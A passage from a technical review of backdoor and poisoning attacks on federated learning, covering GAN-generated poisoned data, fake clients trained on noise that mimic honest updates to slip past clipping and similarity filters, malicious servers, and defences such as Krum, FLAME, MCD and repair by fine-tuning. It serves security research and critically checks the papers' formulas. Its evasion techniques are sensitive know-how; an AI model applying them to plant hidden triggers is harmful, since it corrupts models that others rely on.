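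Many published attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already has the data or knowledge it needs. In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues object that sabotage attacks require the attacker either to know every honest update or to own a large dataset for imitating honest clients. In *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks*, Hao, Hussain and colleagues criticise security tests in which the attacker already knows how the data are distributed.

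### Training a generator against the shared model

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The other, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training solves

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E stands for the average. If D gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the sum is −0.21. If the generator improves until D gives every image 0.5, the sum falls to −1.39.

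The discriminator normally needs real examples of what the generator should imitate. A federated client doesn't have other users' examples, but in every round it joins, the server sends it a model trained on them. According to *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (2018), Hitaj and colleagues showed that a malicious client can use this shared model as its discriminator. A digit classifier scores an image for each digit but has no output for whether the image is real, so the attacker has to adapt its copy, for example by adding an output for fakes.

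*Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* (2019) turned this privacy attack into a poisoning attack. The attacker first behaves like an ordinary client while secretly training a generator to imitate typical examples from other participants' data. If the attacker has no 7s, it can generate some, label them as 1s and train on them. It then scales up the resulting update and sends it to the server. The global model reached more than 80% accuracy on both the attacker's task and the main task.

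*PoisonGAN* (2021) extends the approach. Its data-generation method, Data_Gen, uses each new version of the global model to reconstruct the chosen victims' examples, so the attacker needs to know and have less beforehand. In experiments on a prototype federated system, the attack was effective both as a backdoor and as label flipping, in which the attacker gives images of one class the label of another.

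A later comparison suggests that the generated images add little when the attacker already has suitable data. In *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested label flipping with and without PoisonGAN. In the basic attack, malicious clients relabelled class 6 as class 0. In the other version, they first enlarged their datasets by 10% with generated images. The system had 60 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and between 5% and 30% of the clients were malicious.

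On the three datasets with ten classes each, the generated images lowered the model's accuracy by at most a further 0.39 percentage points. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, the largest further drop was 2.14 points. But these figures measure overall accuracy, not how often the model confused the two classes. In the runs that divided the data evenly, the malicious clients also had real images of every class, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who has to generate images of class 6 without any real ones.

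### What a norm bound would limit

The abstracts of *Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* and *PoisonGAN* mention no test against clipping, so the effect of a norm bound has to be inferred. The bound doesn't interfere with generating the data, because the generator runs on the attacker's device and the server receives none of its images. It does limit the scaled update, by the same amount whether the attacker trained on real or generated data.

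Better data can still help the attacker choose a more effective update within the norm bound, though how much it helps probably depends on the target. A generator that imitates typical 7s gives the attacker common inputs, and Lycklama and colleagues found that a norm bound works much better against common targets than against rare ones. Generated images become more useful under a bound if the attacker adds a patch to them, because no honest client trains the model on patched images with the correct labels.

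Making an update resemble honest ones also uses up some of the permitted length. Suppose the attacker wants to change one parameter by 4 for the backdoor and another by 3 to imitate ordinary training. This update has length 5, so a bound of 3 shrinks the changes to 2.4 and 1.8. Without the imitation, the attacker could change the backdoor parameter by the full 3. Generated data may therefore help the attacker more against a server that filters updates by similarity than against one that only clips them.

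### Backdoors with generated data

Papers in this area use "poisoning" for three kinds of attack. A backdoor affects only inputs with a trigger or a particular rare feature. Targeted mislabelling makes the model confuse one whole class with another, and sabotage lowers its accuracy on all inputs. The distinction matters here because the best-documented GAN attacks are not backdoors.

PI-SBA, from *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack* (2023), plants a backdoor using poisoned data produced by a GAN, in systems where clients' data differ. Because this step is separate from the rest of the attack, an attacker can add it to existing backdoor methods. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and YouTube face images, the attack was effective and hard for current defences to detect.

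An attacker could also try to infer the distribution of the whole population's data. If its own data is mostly 3s but it learns that the population has equal numbers of all ten digits, it can generate the other nine in the right proportions. This should help most in the early rounds, when honest updates point in similar directions and quickly overwrite a backdoor. A malicious update that also contains the shared direction gives honest training less to correct. However, a norm bound limits the update's total length, so including the shared direction leaves less for the backdoor.

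*Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Scheme Based on Generative Adversarial Network* presents Bac_GAN, an attack that uses a GAN to put triggers into clean samples. The attacker needs to have those samples already, so Bac_GAN doesn't solve the problem of missing data.

The server can also be the attacker. *Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022) describes a malicious server that plants a backdoor in one client's copy of the model and sends everyone else a clean one. The server stores the models that clients submit and initialises discriminators with them, which lets it generate a separate dataset for each client. It then simulates the federated system with these datasets and trains another network to recognise which models come from the same client.

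A malicious server can carry out this attack even if clients submit their models anonymously. It could identify clients with up to 92% accuracy, and the backdoored models reached up to 99% accuracy on both clean and triggered images. A norm bound gives no protection because the malicious server would be responsible for enforcing it. Secure aggregation should help, since the attack needs each client's individual model.

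### Backdoors in synthetic data from a shared generator

Honest participants may use generated data too. A company with few training examples might produce more with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. If someone has tampered with that model, the images it generates could contain a backdoor, which the company would then spread without knowing it.

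*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) shows that generated training images can carry invisible triggers. The attack is "clean-label", meaning the images keep their correct labels, so someone checking them would find nothing obviously wrong. The method works on the generator's internal representation of an image, and it raised attack success rates by 46.43% on average with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

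Those experiments didn't involve federated learning, where the norm-bound formula suggests the danger would be greater. If all 30 clients in a round train on the poisoned images, their combined updates can move the model up to 30 times as far as one client's could. Each update would have an ordinary length, so clipping would remove little. Krum and FLAME would also find no clean majority, because most updates would carry the same backdoor. Checking the synthetic data before clients train on it looks more promising than filtering their updates.

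### Relabelling while generating

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses targeted mislabelling to make classifiers for industrial images confuse a source class with a target class, without a trigger. The attackers already have some real images from the source class, so the generator doesn't have to reconstruct other users' data.

The attackers use a conditional GAN, in which the generator and discriminator both also receive a label. Suppose the attackers want the model to classify scratches on steel as patches. During training, they give the discriminator real pictures of scratches labelled "patches", along with other images labelled correctly, and treat all these pairs as genuine. The generator receives the label "patches" and learns to produce images that the discriminator accepts as genuine for that label.

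The discriminator also accepts real patches under that label, so the generator could in principle produce harmless, correctly labelled images. But the method samples equal numbers of source images and other images. With six equally common classes, scratches labelled "patches" outnumber real patches five to one. The sample images become more like the source class as training continues, which suggests that the generator learned what the attackers wanted. (The printed formula for the generator's loss would teach it to fail the discriminator's test. The text describes the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

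The experiments used pictures of faults on power lines, defects in steel and surface textures. Ten of the 20 clients took part in each round, and 40% of the participants were malicious. From round 50 to round 200, the malicious clients trained only on generated images. The average attack success rate was 83.97%, between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points higher than for three other attacks. The results section makes clear that 83.97% is the success rate, although the abstract presents it as the improvement over those attacks.

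Main-task accuracy fell by 8.87 points on average, to 85.13%. Even a perfectly targeted attack would reduce it, because misclassifying every image of one class lowers accuracy by up to 16.7 points when six classes are equally common. A server with a few clean examples could detect this by checking each class's accuracy, whereas a true backdoor can leave every class's accuracy unchanged until an input contains the trigger.

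PoiCGAN doesn't depend on scaling up the attackers' updates. When Liu, Lv and colleagues increased the scaling factor on the steel images, the attack success rate rose but main-task accuracy fell sharply, so they recommend leaving updates unscaled. With four attackers among ten clients, the attackers can still contribute up to 40% of the total update length that a norm bound allows. The researchers didn't test norm clipping alone, but the attack succeeded 56.5% of the time against FLAME, which includes clipping updates to the median length.

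The attack's success rate averaged 67.17% across Krum, the robust learning rate and FLAME, compared with 16–30% for the other attacks. But the conditions favoured the attackers, because Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers in a round of ten and these rounds contained about four.

### Sabotage with deliberately poor images

Sun, Gao and colleagues designed VagueGAN, a GAN that generates images that statistically resemble real ones but contain harmful noise. Each malicious client trains the generator on its own data before federated training starts, then replaces all its real images with generated ones and keeps the correct labels. The attack has no trigger or target class, and only lowers the model's accuracy.

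A number κ between 0 and 1 controls how much the loss function restricts the generator. The paper derives the relation

p_g(x) = (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) · p_d(x)

where p_g and p_d are the probability densities of generated and real images. With the usual κ of 0.2, generated images would be two-thirds as likely as real ones at every point. This is impossible, because both densities must add up to 1 over all images. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the attack than the derivation.

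The table shows main-task accuracy in per cent when 30% of clients are malicious and all clients have similar data. "Heavy noise" means the attacker adds random noise directly to real images.

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping | Label flipping with PoisonGAN | Heavy noise | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73 | 98.11 | 98.04 | 98.11 | 97.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97 | 85.48 | 85.09 | 85.56 | 84.77 |
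| CIFAR-10 | 76.28 | 72.85 | 72.66 | 73.11 | 71.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.71 | 46.68 | 46.93 | 48.58 | 39.38 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.25 | 42.01 | 41.40 | 36.17 | 29.35 |

VagueGAN did the most damage on every dataset. The damage was large on the two datasets with 100 classes, but little more than one percentage point on MNIST.

In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025), each client has only some of the digits. A malicious client uses a conditional GAN to generate the missing digits and mislabels them. This is closer to the 2019 attack, but the aim is again to lower overall accuracy.

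### Detecting generated data by its consistency

Sun, Gao and colleagues noticed that a client using VagueGAN sent similar models round after round, because it trained on generated images with similar features. Honest clients' models varied more, and the researchers' Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD) uses this difference.

The server collects each client's models over 80 rounds and reduces each one to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. It then calculates the centre of each client's models and their average distance from that centre, called the footprint. A trusted client provides a reference, and clients close to it help set the baseline. If a client has centre c and footprint d, and the baseline values are c₀ and d₀, its abnormality score is

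h = ‖c − c₀‖/d₀ + 2 · |d₀ − d|

In the test with PoisonGAN, one malicious client had its centre at (19.61, −0.24) and a footprint of 3.68. The baseline had its centre at (−4.57, 0.44) and a footprint of 4.15. The distance of 24.19 between the centres added 5.83 to the client's score, and the difference in footprints added 0.94, for a total of 6.77. The distance between centres was enough to expose this client. VagueGAN's clients had centres close to the baseline, but their footprints were only 0.92 to 1.35, compared with 3.29 to 8.33 for honest clients.

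| Attack | Scores of the four malicious clients | Scores of the 16 honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 8.17–9.13 | 0.65–4.18 |
| Label flipping with PoisonGAN | 6.77–8.67 | 0.47–2.55 |
| Light noise | 6.41–13.71 | 0.82–3.05 |
| Heavy noise | 24.09–46.98 | 0.46–1.92 |
| VagueGAN | 7.90–8.92 | 0.17–3.49 |

The server excludes clients whose score is more than δ times the median, where δ is between 1 and 3. The median score for VagueGAN is about 1.57, so δ must be above 2.2 to keep all the honest clients. With δ = 1.5, the server would remove the four attackers and four honest clients.

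The published VagueGAN scores also don't match the printed formula. An honest client with a footprint of 8.33, above the baseline of 5.55, should score about 6, but the table gives 0.43. The server seems to have counted only footprints below the baseline. Under the printed formula, the attackers still rank highest, at 8.7 to 9.7, but the highest honest score rises to 6.0.

MCD works only if the same client takes part many times. In the default set-up of 60 clients and ten per round, a client appears about 13 times in 80 rounds. A client that takes part once has a footprint of zero, because its only model is also its centre, so it would look suspiciously consistent. MCD also requires access to individual models, which secure aggregation would hide. Sun, Gao and colleagues add that the defence works when the attacker keeps using the same generator, but that attackers who vary its settings could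 become undetectable. None of the attacks in the table is a true backdoor, so the scores don't show whether MCD would detect one.

### Where generation fails

A generator trained against a classifier learns what makes an image typical of its class, but it may not reproduce the variety within that class. When each class is one person's face, a typical image can look like that person, but a class such as "car" covers different models, colours and angles. Training on near-identical cars might not preserve main-task accuracy, and it wouldn't give the attacker the rare images that work best under a norm bound.

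Larger images are harder to generate. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16 times as many. GAN training can also be unstable or fail to converge. Liu, Lv and colleagues judged their generated images by eye and found the most complex ones, the power-line pictures, the most convincing. They explain that differences are harder to see in complex images. An image that looks convincing to a person may still lack features that the classifier needs.

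On the texture images, PoiCGAN's attack success rate rose as the generator trained longer, then fell. Early images lacked clear features of the source class. According to Liu, Lv and colleagues, later images became so realistic that the attack amounted to ordinary label flipping, which conflicts more with the main task. They found 200 training rounds best, with a success rate of 80% and main-task accuracy close to 90%.

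A client who relies on the shared model also needs that model to be accurate. Early versions are of little use for imitating other users' data, and the client receives a better one only when the server selects it again, which may never happen in a large population of phones. The client could train its generator against a single saved copy, but would miss the repeated updates that PoisonGAN uses. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* also argues that Hitaj and colleagues' attack is less effective in federated learning, where the malicious client has less influence on the shared model.

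VagueGAN and PoiCGAN avoid the wait by learning from the attacker's own data, but this requires the attacker to already have suitable data. A small amount may be enough, since Wen and colleagues' Anticipate attack remained strong with only 100 real images. Other attackers use no task data and train on unrelated shadow data instead.

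## Backdoors trained on unrelated data or noise

Cao and Gong's fake clients needed no training data because they only had to ruin the model. Li and colleagues' attack, DarkFed, uses fake clients to plant a backdoor instead. These clients make up about 20% of all clients and train on shadow data, such as unrelated photos from the web or images of random noise. Li and colleagues describe DarkFed as the first backdoor attack on federated learning that needs no data from the task.

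### Copying the model's own answers

The attacker has to teach the model a trigger without damaging its accuracy on images the attacker doesn't have. DarkFed's loss function has a part for each goal. If w is the global model and w′ is the attacker's copy, the attacker looks for the w′ that minimises

Σ ℓ(w′(x), w(x)) + Σ ℓ(w′(x̃), t)

The clean part on the left uses unaltered shadow images x, and the trigger part on the right uses shadow images x̃ with the trigger added. The global model gives an image x a list of scores w(x), one for each class. The target class is t, and ℓ measures how far an output is from the desired one.

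The clean part lets the attacker train without correct labels. A photo of a stop sign doesn't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but a global model trained on CIFAR-10 still gives it a score for each class, perhaps 2.1 for "truck", 1.4 for "car" and −0.3 for "bird". The clean part trains the attacker's copy to reproduce those scores. The copy starts out identical to the global model, so the clean part starts at its minimum. When training on the trigger changes the scores, the clean part pulls them back. If the attacker labelled the sign "truck", training would keep raising that score and could also change how the model classifies CIFAR-10 photos.

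The trigger part teaches the model to connect the trigger with the target class. Li and colleagues argue that this connection depends little on the rest of the image, so almost any background works. Their argument makes sense for a pattern the attacker can add to any image, but it doesn't apply to a semantic trigger such as a green car, because neither road signs nor noise contain green cars.

Even if the loss function keeps a model's scores on road signs unchanged, its scores on cats and ships may still change. Li and colleagues expect that matching the scores will keep the changes to the model small, and they tested this with several kinds of shadow data.

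### Road signs and random noise

This test fine-tuned a clean model on each shadow dataset, with no honest clients and no defence. The models classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. Each of these datasets also served as shadow data, along with three kinds of noise. In the noise images, every pixel value is a random number between 0 and 1. Uniform noise makes all values equally likely, while wide and narrow Gaussian noise have a mean of 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2 respectively. The table shows attack success rate (ASR) followed by main-task accuracy, in per cent.

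| Shadow data | CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-100 model | GTSRB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00 / 89.17 | 100.00 / 78.97 | 100.00 / 93.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.00 / 89.14 | 100.00 / 79.09 | 100.00 / 93.13 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 99.81 / 88.93 | 100.00 / 78.46 | 100.00 / 93.34 |
| Wide Gaussian noise | 98.36 / 88.90 | 96.72 / 78.06 | 99.35 / 93.08 |
| Narrow Gaussian noise | 79.63 / 89.02 | 75.25 / 78.19 | 83.54 / 92.60 |
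| Uniform noise | 93.19 / 89.06 | 95.45 / 78.17 | 97.99 / 93.23 |

The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was about 89% with every shadow dataset, including CIFAR-10 itself. Noise preserved accuracy almost as well as real photos did. This suggests that the model stays accurate in large part because the attack starts from a trained model and changes it only slightly.

The type of noise had more effect on ASR. Li and colleagues suspect that narrow Gaussian noise did worst because its images vary less. The results fit this explanation. If the researchers clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, the standard deviations were about 0.43 for wide Gaussian noise, 0.29 for uniform noise and 0.20 for narrow Gaussian noise. ASR falls in the same order for all three models.

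Without images that already belong to the target class, the 79.63% for narrow noise would be about 77%.

### Imitating honest updates

The server might clip or reject the fake clients' updates, so DarkFed adds three penalties to the loss function that make the updates resemble honest ones in size, distribution and mutual consistency.

The size penalty keeps the backdoored model close to the current global model by increasing with the distance between them. The distribution penalty keeps the update's direction about as similar to honest updates as honest updates are to one another. Fake clients can't see honest updates, and simulating them with shadow data could give a misleading direction, so the attacker uses past global models to predict the next global model. The consistency penalty stops the fake clients' updates from resembling one another too closely. Li and colleagues aim for a cosine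 similarity of zero in both directional penalties, because honest updates are nearly at right angles to one another late in training.

The size penalty makes norm bounding less effective even if the attacker doesn't know the bound M. Wan and colleagues found that malicious updates in 3DFed, which uses a similar constraint, could be even shorter than honest ones and still plant a backdoor without a boost. A bound close to the length of honest updates would leave such updates unchanged.

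However, the consistency penalty reduces the fake clients' combined effect. In a round of 20 clients with η = 1, four updates of length M at right angles to one another move the model by only 0.1M, half as far as aligned updates would. The attacker accepts this smaller movement to get past similarity checks.

Aiming for a cosine similarity of zero could also make the malicious updates too uniform. In the 3DFed test, the similarity between malicious updates was about −0.08, while Wan and colleagues found values from −0.54 to 0.77 between honest pairs. Where honest similarities vary this widely, a group of clients whose updates are all nearly at right angles might stand out. Neither DarkFed's tests nor the 3DFed test includes a filter that checks for this.

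### Results against clipping and filters

The federated experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them fake, and the server selected 20 clients at random each round. The fake clients trained on road signs when the task was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-100 when the task was road signs. The global model was already trained when the attack began.

The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with DarkFed's main-task accuracy in the last column. Model replacement and 3DFed used real task data. The RFLBAT defence reduces each update to a few numbers, groups similar updates and rejects outliers.

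| Defence | Model replacement | 3DFed | DarkFed | Accuracy with DarkFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.16 | 99.85 | 99.18 | 89.54 |
| Norm clipping | 97.93 | 98.71 | 99.20 | 90.26 |
| FLAME | 9.74 | 99.89 | 98.51 | 89.96 |
| RFLBAT | 8.84 | 96.18 | 99.18 | 90.24 |
| FoolsGold | 9.77 | 98.51 | 98.52 | 89.49 |

Before the attack, the model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.77% and an accuracy of 90.15%, so model replacement failed in the three cases where its ASR was below 10%. DarkFed reached an ASR of almost 100% within about 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and within about ten rounds on road signs. It lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on both CIFAR tasks and by one to three points on road signs. When the fake clients used wide Gaussian noise instead of photos, ASR on CIFAR-10 was still close to 90%.

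The norm-clipping result doesn't show that DarkFed needed its size penalty, because model replacement succeeded 97.93% of the time under the same defence without one. This was probably because an average round included four attackers. Li and colleagues also don't report the bound they used or test DarkFed with each penalty removed. The other three defences provide better evidence that imitating honest updates helps, since each stopped model replacement but not DarkFed. But the two attacks differ in other ways, so it isn't clear which penalty matters most.

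The FLAME result may also depend on how similar the honest clients' data were, which Li and colleagues don't specify. Wan and colleagues found that 3DFed reached an ASR of 97.50% against FLAME on CIFAR-10 when clients' data differed moderately, but only 9.67% when the data were similar.

### If fake clients can't reach 20%

Identity checks may keep the share of fake clients well below the 20% used in the main experiments. Li and colleagues tested smaller shares, but only against FLAME. With 5% fake clients, ASR was 95.85% on CIFAR-10, 94.30% on CIFAR-100 and 99.94% on road signs. At this share, a round contains one fake client on average, and about 32% of rounds contain none.

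A 5% share also costs about a fifth as much as a 20% share. If an app with a million genuine users accepts only real phones, the attacker needs about 53,000 phones to reach 5%, which would cost $1.3 million at Shejwalkar and colleagues' price. For an app with 10,000 users, a 5% share would cost about $13,000.

But model replacement and 3DFed failed under norm clipping at a share of 1%, and Li and colleagues don't test DarkFed at that share. They also don't test it against norm clipping at any share below 20%, so their results don't show that DarkFed would work where the older attacks failed. FLAME clips updates to the median length, so the 5% result suggests that a bound near the length of honest updates might not be enough, but it doesn't test this directly.

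A smaller share of fake clients also makes it harder for the attacker to predict the next global model. If 20 of 100 clients are fake and 20 clients take part in each round, the attacker receives the global model in more than 99% of rounds. With five fake clients, it misses the model in about a third of rounds, and with one, it misses it in four out of five. Having fewer fake clients also gives the backdoor more time to fade between attacks. Li and colleagues report no test of how long the backdoor lasts once the fake clients stop taking part.

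### If training starts from scratch

Planting a backdoor with DarkFed would be harder if the global model were untrained. The clean part of the loss function preserves the global model's current answers, including its mistakes, so fake clients would add nothing useful to the main task while honest clients were changing the model quickly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in very early rounds soon faded. Early honest updates are also similar to one another, so updates at right angles to them would be easier to detect.

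But the attacker can wait to inject the backdoor, which Li and colleagues argue only needs to work when the model is nearly finished. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes another attack that injects its backdoor late in training, when honest updates have less effect. Before then, the attacker can help with the main task by sending updates that imitate the overall data distribution. Fake clients without task data can't easily do this, so a server that tracks each client's contribution to main-task accuracy might notice them before the attack begins.

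The experiments therefore apply more to a system that keeps updating an established model than to one that trains a new model and then stops.

### If the server inspects the models

DarkFed's penalties make malicious updates resemble benign ones in the properties that clipping and filtering defences measure, but they don't directly hide how a model behaves or processes a trigger.

DeepSight compares how clients' models and the global model score random inputs. A fake client that trains on noise learns to give noise almost the same scores as the global model. Several such clients could therefore have similar results in this comparison, while honest clients' scores would change in different ways. However, DeepSight also checks whether a group's training data look suspiciously narrow, and Li and colleagues don't test DeepSight.

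Wan and colleagues, several of whom also wrote DarkFed, designed MARS to detect neurons that respond strongly to a trigger. They define a neuron's backdoor energy as the average change in its output when someone adds the trigger to an image. The server has neither the trigger nor the clients' images, so MARS estimates this energy from the neuron's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the neuron can magnify a change in its input. For a simple neuron with weights (3, 4), the constant is 5, so an input change of length 0.1 can change its output by at most 0.5.

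MARS takes the highest 5% of these values from each layer and uses them to divide the clients' models into two groups. It compares models by Wasserstein distance, which sorts the values first and so ignores which neurons they come from. Suppose two backdoored models have the values (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest model has five values of 1. Euclidean distance places the first backdoored model closer to the honest one (5.48) than to the other backdoored one (6.16). The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 between the backdoored models and at least 2 between either of them and the honest one. Comparing models this way should help against DarkFed, whose fake clients deliberately send dissimilar updates.

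If the groups differ enough, MARS discards the one with the higher values. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, it removed every malicious model and kept every honest one. The attack success rate was 9.86% for 3DFed and 10.03% for CerP, about what a clean model would score. Both attacks constrain their updates in ways similar to DarkFed. Wan and colleagues discuss DarkFed as an attack that gets past existing defences, but they don't include it in their experiments.

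Inspecting only the finished model may be less reliable. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean data, and found that existing methods failed on most pre-trained models. The study doesn't directly test MARS's approach of comparing several clients' models within a round, but it suggests that a server without clean data shouldn't treat a passed scan of the final model as proof that it has no backdoor.

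A server with clean data could try to remove the backdoor by training the model further. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images to remove an ordinary patch backdoor planted by one malicious client out of 20, but they didn't test DarkFed. DarkFed's size penalty may make its backdoor easier to remove this way, though repeated updates from many fake clients could strengthen it. The amount of clean data probably matters too, since Lian and colleagues' repair with only 100 images left the attack success rate above 80%.

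### Newer attacks

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also combines fake clients with artificial data. One malicious client creates the fake ones to increase the effect of its poisoned model. According to the paper, earlier attacks with fake clients rely on shared client data, which is resource-intensive and impractical where privacy matters. The paper describes its method as a poisoning attack, a broader category than backdoors, so the method's success wouldn't necessarily mean a hidden trigger works.

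Unlike DarkFed, *DOPA* (2025) attacks from a single client. The experiments use CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 100 clients and ten per round, so the attacker is still 1% of the clients. Training again starts from a clean, pre-trained model. The attack takes place within the first 50 rounds, and the main ASR figure is the average over the next ten. If clients are selected at random, the attacker would take part in about five of those 50 rounds.

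## Defences tested against attackers who adapt

Many of the defences described so far did well against attacks that didn't take them into account. Fenaux and colleagues consider a stronger attacker, who knows the server's defence and sees every honest update before sending their own. They argue that no single defence withstands this attacker, and they propose Hammer and Anvil, which applies a filter or norm bound during training and then repairs the finished model.

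### Large and small deviations

The argument depends on how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones. For a given round, this distance is

δ = ‖E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update]‖₂

where E stands for the expected value. If honest updates average (1, 0) and malicious ones average (1, 3), δ is 3.

The first proposition is that filters and norm bounds work better as δ grows, because malicious updates stand out more when most clients are honest. From this, Fenaux and colleagues conclude that there is some value δ₁ above which such a defence always stops the backdoor. The second proposition is that further training on clean data works better as δ shrinks, because the model is then closer to one that has seen only clean data. So there should also be a value δ₂ below which repair always removes the backdoor. An attacker who faces both defences can succeed only if

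δ₂ ≤ δ ≤ δ₁

Suppose a filter stops any attack with δ above δ₁ = 5, and repair removes any attack with δ below δ₂ = 2. The attacker can use any δ up to 5 against the filter alone, and any δ from 2 upwards against repair alone. When both are used, only values from 2 to 5 work. If δ₂ were greater than δ₁, no value would work.

These arguments are informal and don't show how wide the remaining range is. They also fit norm bounding poorly, because a bound shortens a large update to length M but still adds it to the average, so a very large δ doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. In addition, δ describes a single round. If attackers push the model by 0.1 towards the same backdoor in each of 100 rounds and honest training doesn't undo it, the total change is 10, and the server has to repair a strong backdoor even though every update was small.

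### Breaking the defences separately

Fenaux and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, divided evenly among 20 clients that all took part in every round. Depending on the test, one, two, four or eight clients were malicious. The trigger was either a patch or a pattern blended into the image. They counted an attack as successful if its attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50%.

Norm bounding was the easiest defence to beat. The attacker only has to scale its update to the norm bound M, so it doesn't need to see the honest updates. One malicious client among 20 reached an attack success rate of 90.5% with the patch and 99.1% with the blended pattern, while main-task accuracy stayed at about 88%. In a comparison of different bounds with eight attackers, the backdoor worked under every bound tested. Tighter bounds delayed it but lowered accuracy by up to 20%. This comparison doesn't show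 whether a tighter bound would have stopped a single attacker.

Sun and colleagues' norm bound had stopped one attacker among 30 clients, but that attacker targeted ordinary images of the digit 7, and honest clients' data contradicted the attacker's labels. In this experiment, no honest client had images with the trigger.

Against Krum, the attacker mixes its malicious update with the average honest one:

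submitted update = α · malicious + (1 − α) · honest average

A smaller α brings the malicious update closer to the honest ones. In the test with one attacker, α stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, and Krum selected the malicious update in every round. Main-task accuracy improved because the malicious update contained the average of all the honest updates, whereas Krum normally applies only one client's update. Several attackers can get better Krum scores by submitting identical updates, because the distance between them is zero.

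The third target was the median of means, in which the server divides clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages for each parameter. If three groups average 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, the median is 1.0. An attacker in the middle group can raise that group's average to 50, which moves the median to 1.2. The attacker can cause a small shift like this in every parameter. One attacker failed against this defence, but two reached an ASR of 99.8% with the patch by scaling up their updates. This contradicts the first proposition, because a larger δ didn't make the defence more effective.

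A revised version of the paper claims that at most four malicious clients are enough to break 13 existing defences. It describes attacks on all 13 but tests only seven of them.

### Adding a repair step

To repair the backdoored model, Fenaux and colleagues adapted super-fine-tuning, which trains the finished model on clean data while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. In their federated setting, the original method ruined the model without removing the backdoor. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, solved this with one attacker but not with eight.

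The table shows the patch trigger's ASR in per cent after repair with 2,000 clean images (4% of the training set). The last column gives the range of main-task accuracy across the four attacker counts.

| Defence during training | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 8 attackers | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 93.7 | 91.5 | 98.7 | 79.0–82.2 |
| Norm bound | 17.3 | 40.3 | 67.9 | 84.0 | 83.5–84.2 |
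| Median of means | 4.8 | 84.7 | 96.7 | 90.8 | 78.7–81.8 |
| Krum | 11.7 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 36.3 | 74.9–76.2 |

Before repair, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% in every case except the median of means with one attacker. Against a single attacker, a norm bound and repair each failed alone, but together they reduced ASR to 17.3%. The combination failed against four attackers, who can push the model four times as far per round as one can. Krum applies only one update per round, so additional attackers gain less.

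Krum with repair, which Fenaux and colleagues call Krum⁺, kept the attack success rate below 50% for both triggers and every number of attackers. They report that it lowered main-task accuracy by at most 4.05 points compared with Krum alone, which had already made the model less accurate. Models trained with a norm bound were 10 to 13 points more accurate before repair than the Krum models were after it, and repair lowered their accuracy by only two to four points.

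With 500 clean images, the norm bound and repair stopped six of the eight attacks, compared with four when the server had 2,000. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits the smaller dataset and loses more of what it had learned, including the backdoor. The model also lost much of its accuracy on the main task. For the patch attacks, this accuracy fell to between 68% and 73% with the norm bound and between 59% and 64% with Krum.

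### How hard were the tests?

If an attack success rate (ASR) below 50% counts as a successful defence, Krum⁺ failed once, in a run with only 100 clean images that ended with an ASR of 67.7%. That standard also counts the result with eight attackers as a success, although 36% of patched images still produced the attacker's answer.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the main test with clients whose data differed, and Krum⁺ again kept ASR below 50% with up to eight attackers. On MNIST, Krum⁺ reduced ASR to between 9% and 24% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.59 points. But the repair used 2,400 clean digits, and a model trained on those alone was 94.67% accurate. The least accurate repaired model reached 97.39%, so federated learning added less than three points. The revised paper reports three combinations that withstood up to eight attackers in these settings.

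Krum⁺ also stopped all seven older attacks it was tested against. This is limited evidence for Krum⁺, because Krum alone stopped five of them. One of those five, the distributed backdoor attack, had an attack success rate of only 1.4% even without a defence.

The two attacks that got past Krum were versions of model replacement. After one of them, the model had an attack success rate of 100% but a main-task accuracy of 10%, the same accuracy it would get by assigning every image to the target class. Repair raised its accuracy to 73%, close to that of the other Krum⁺ models. Much of the final accuracy may therefore come from the server's clean images.

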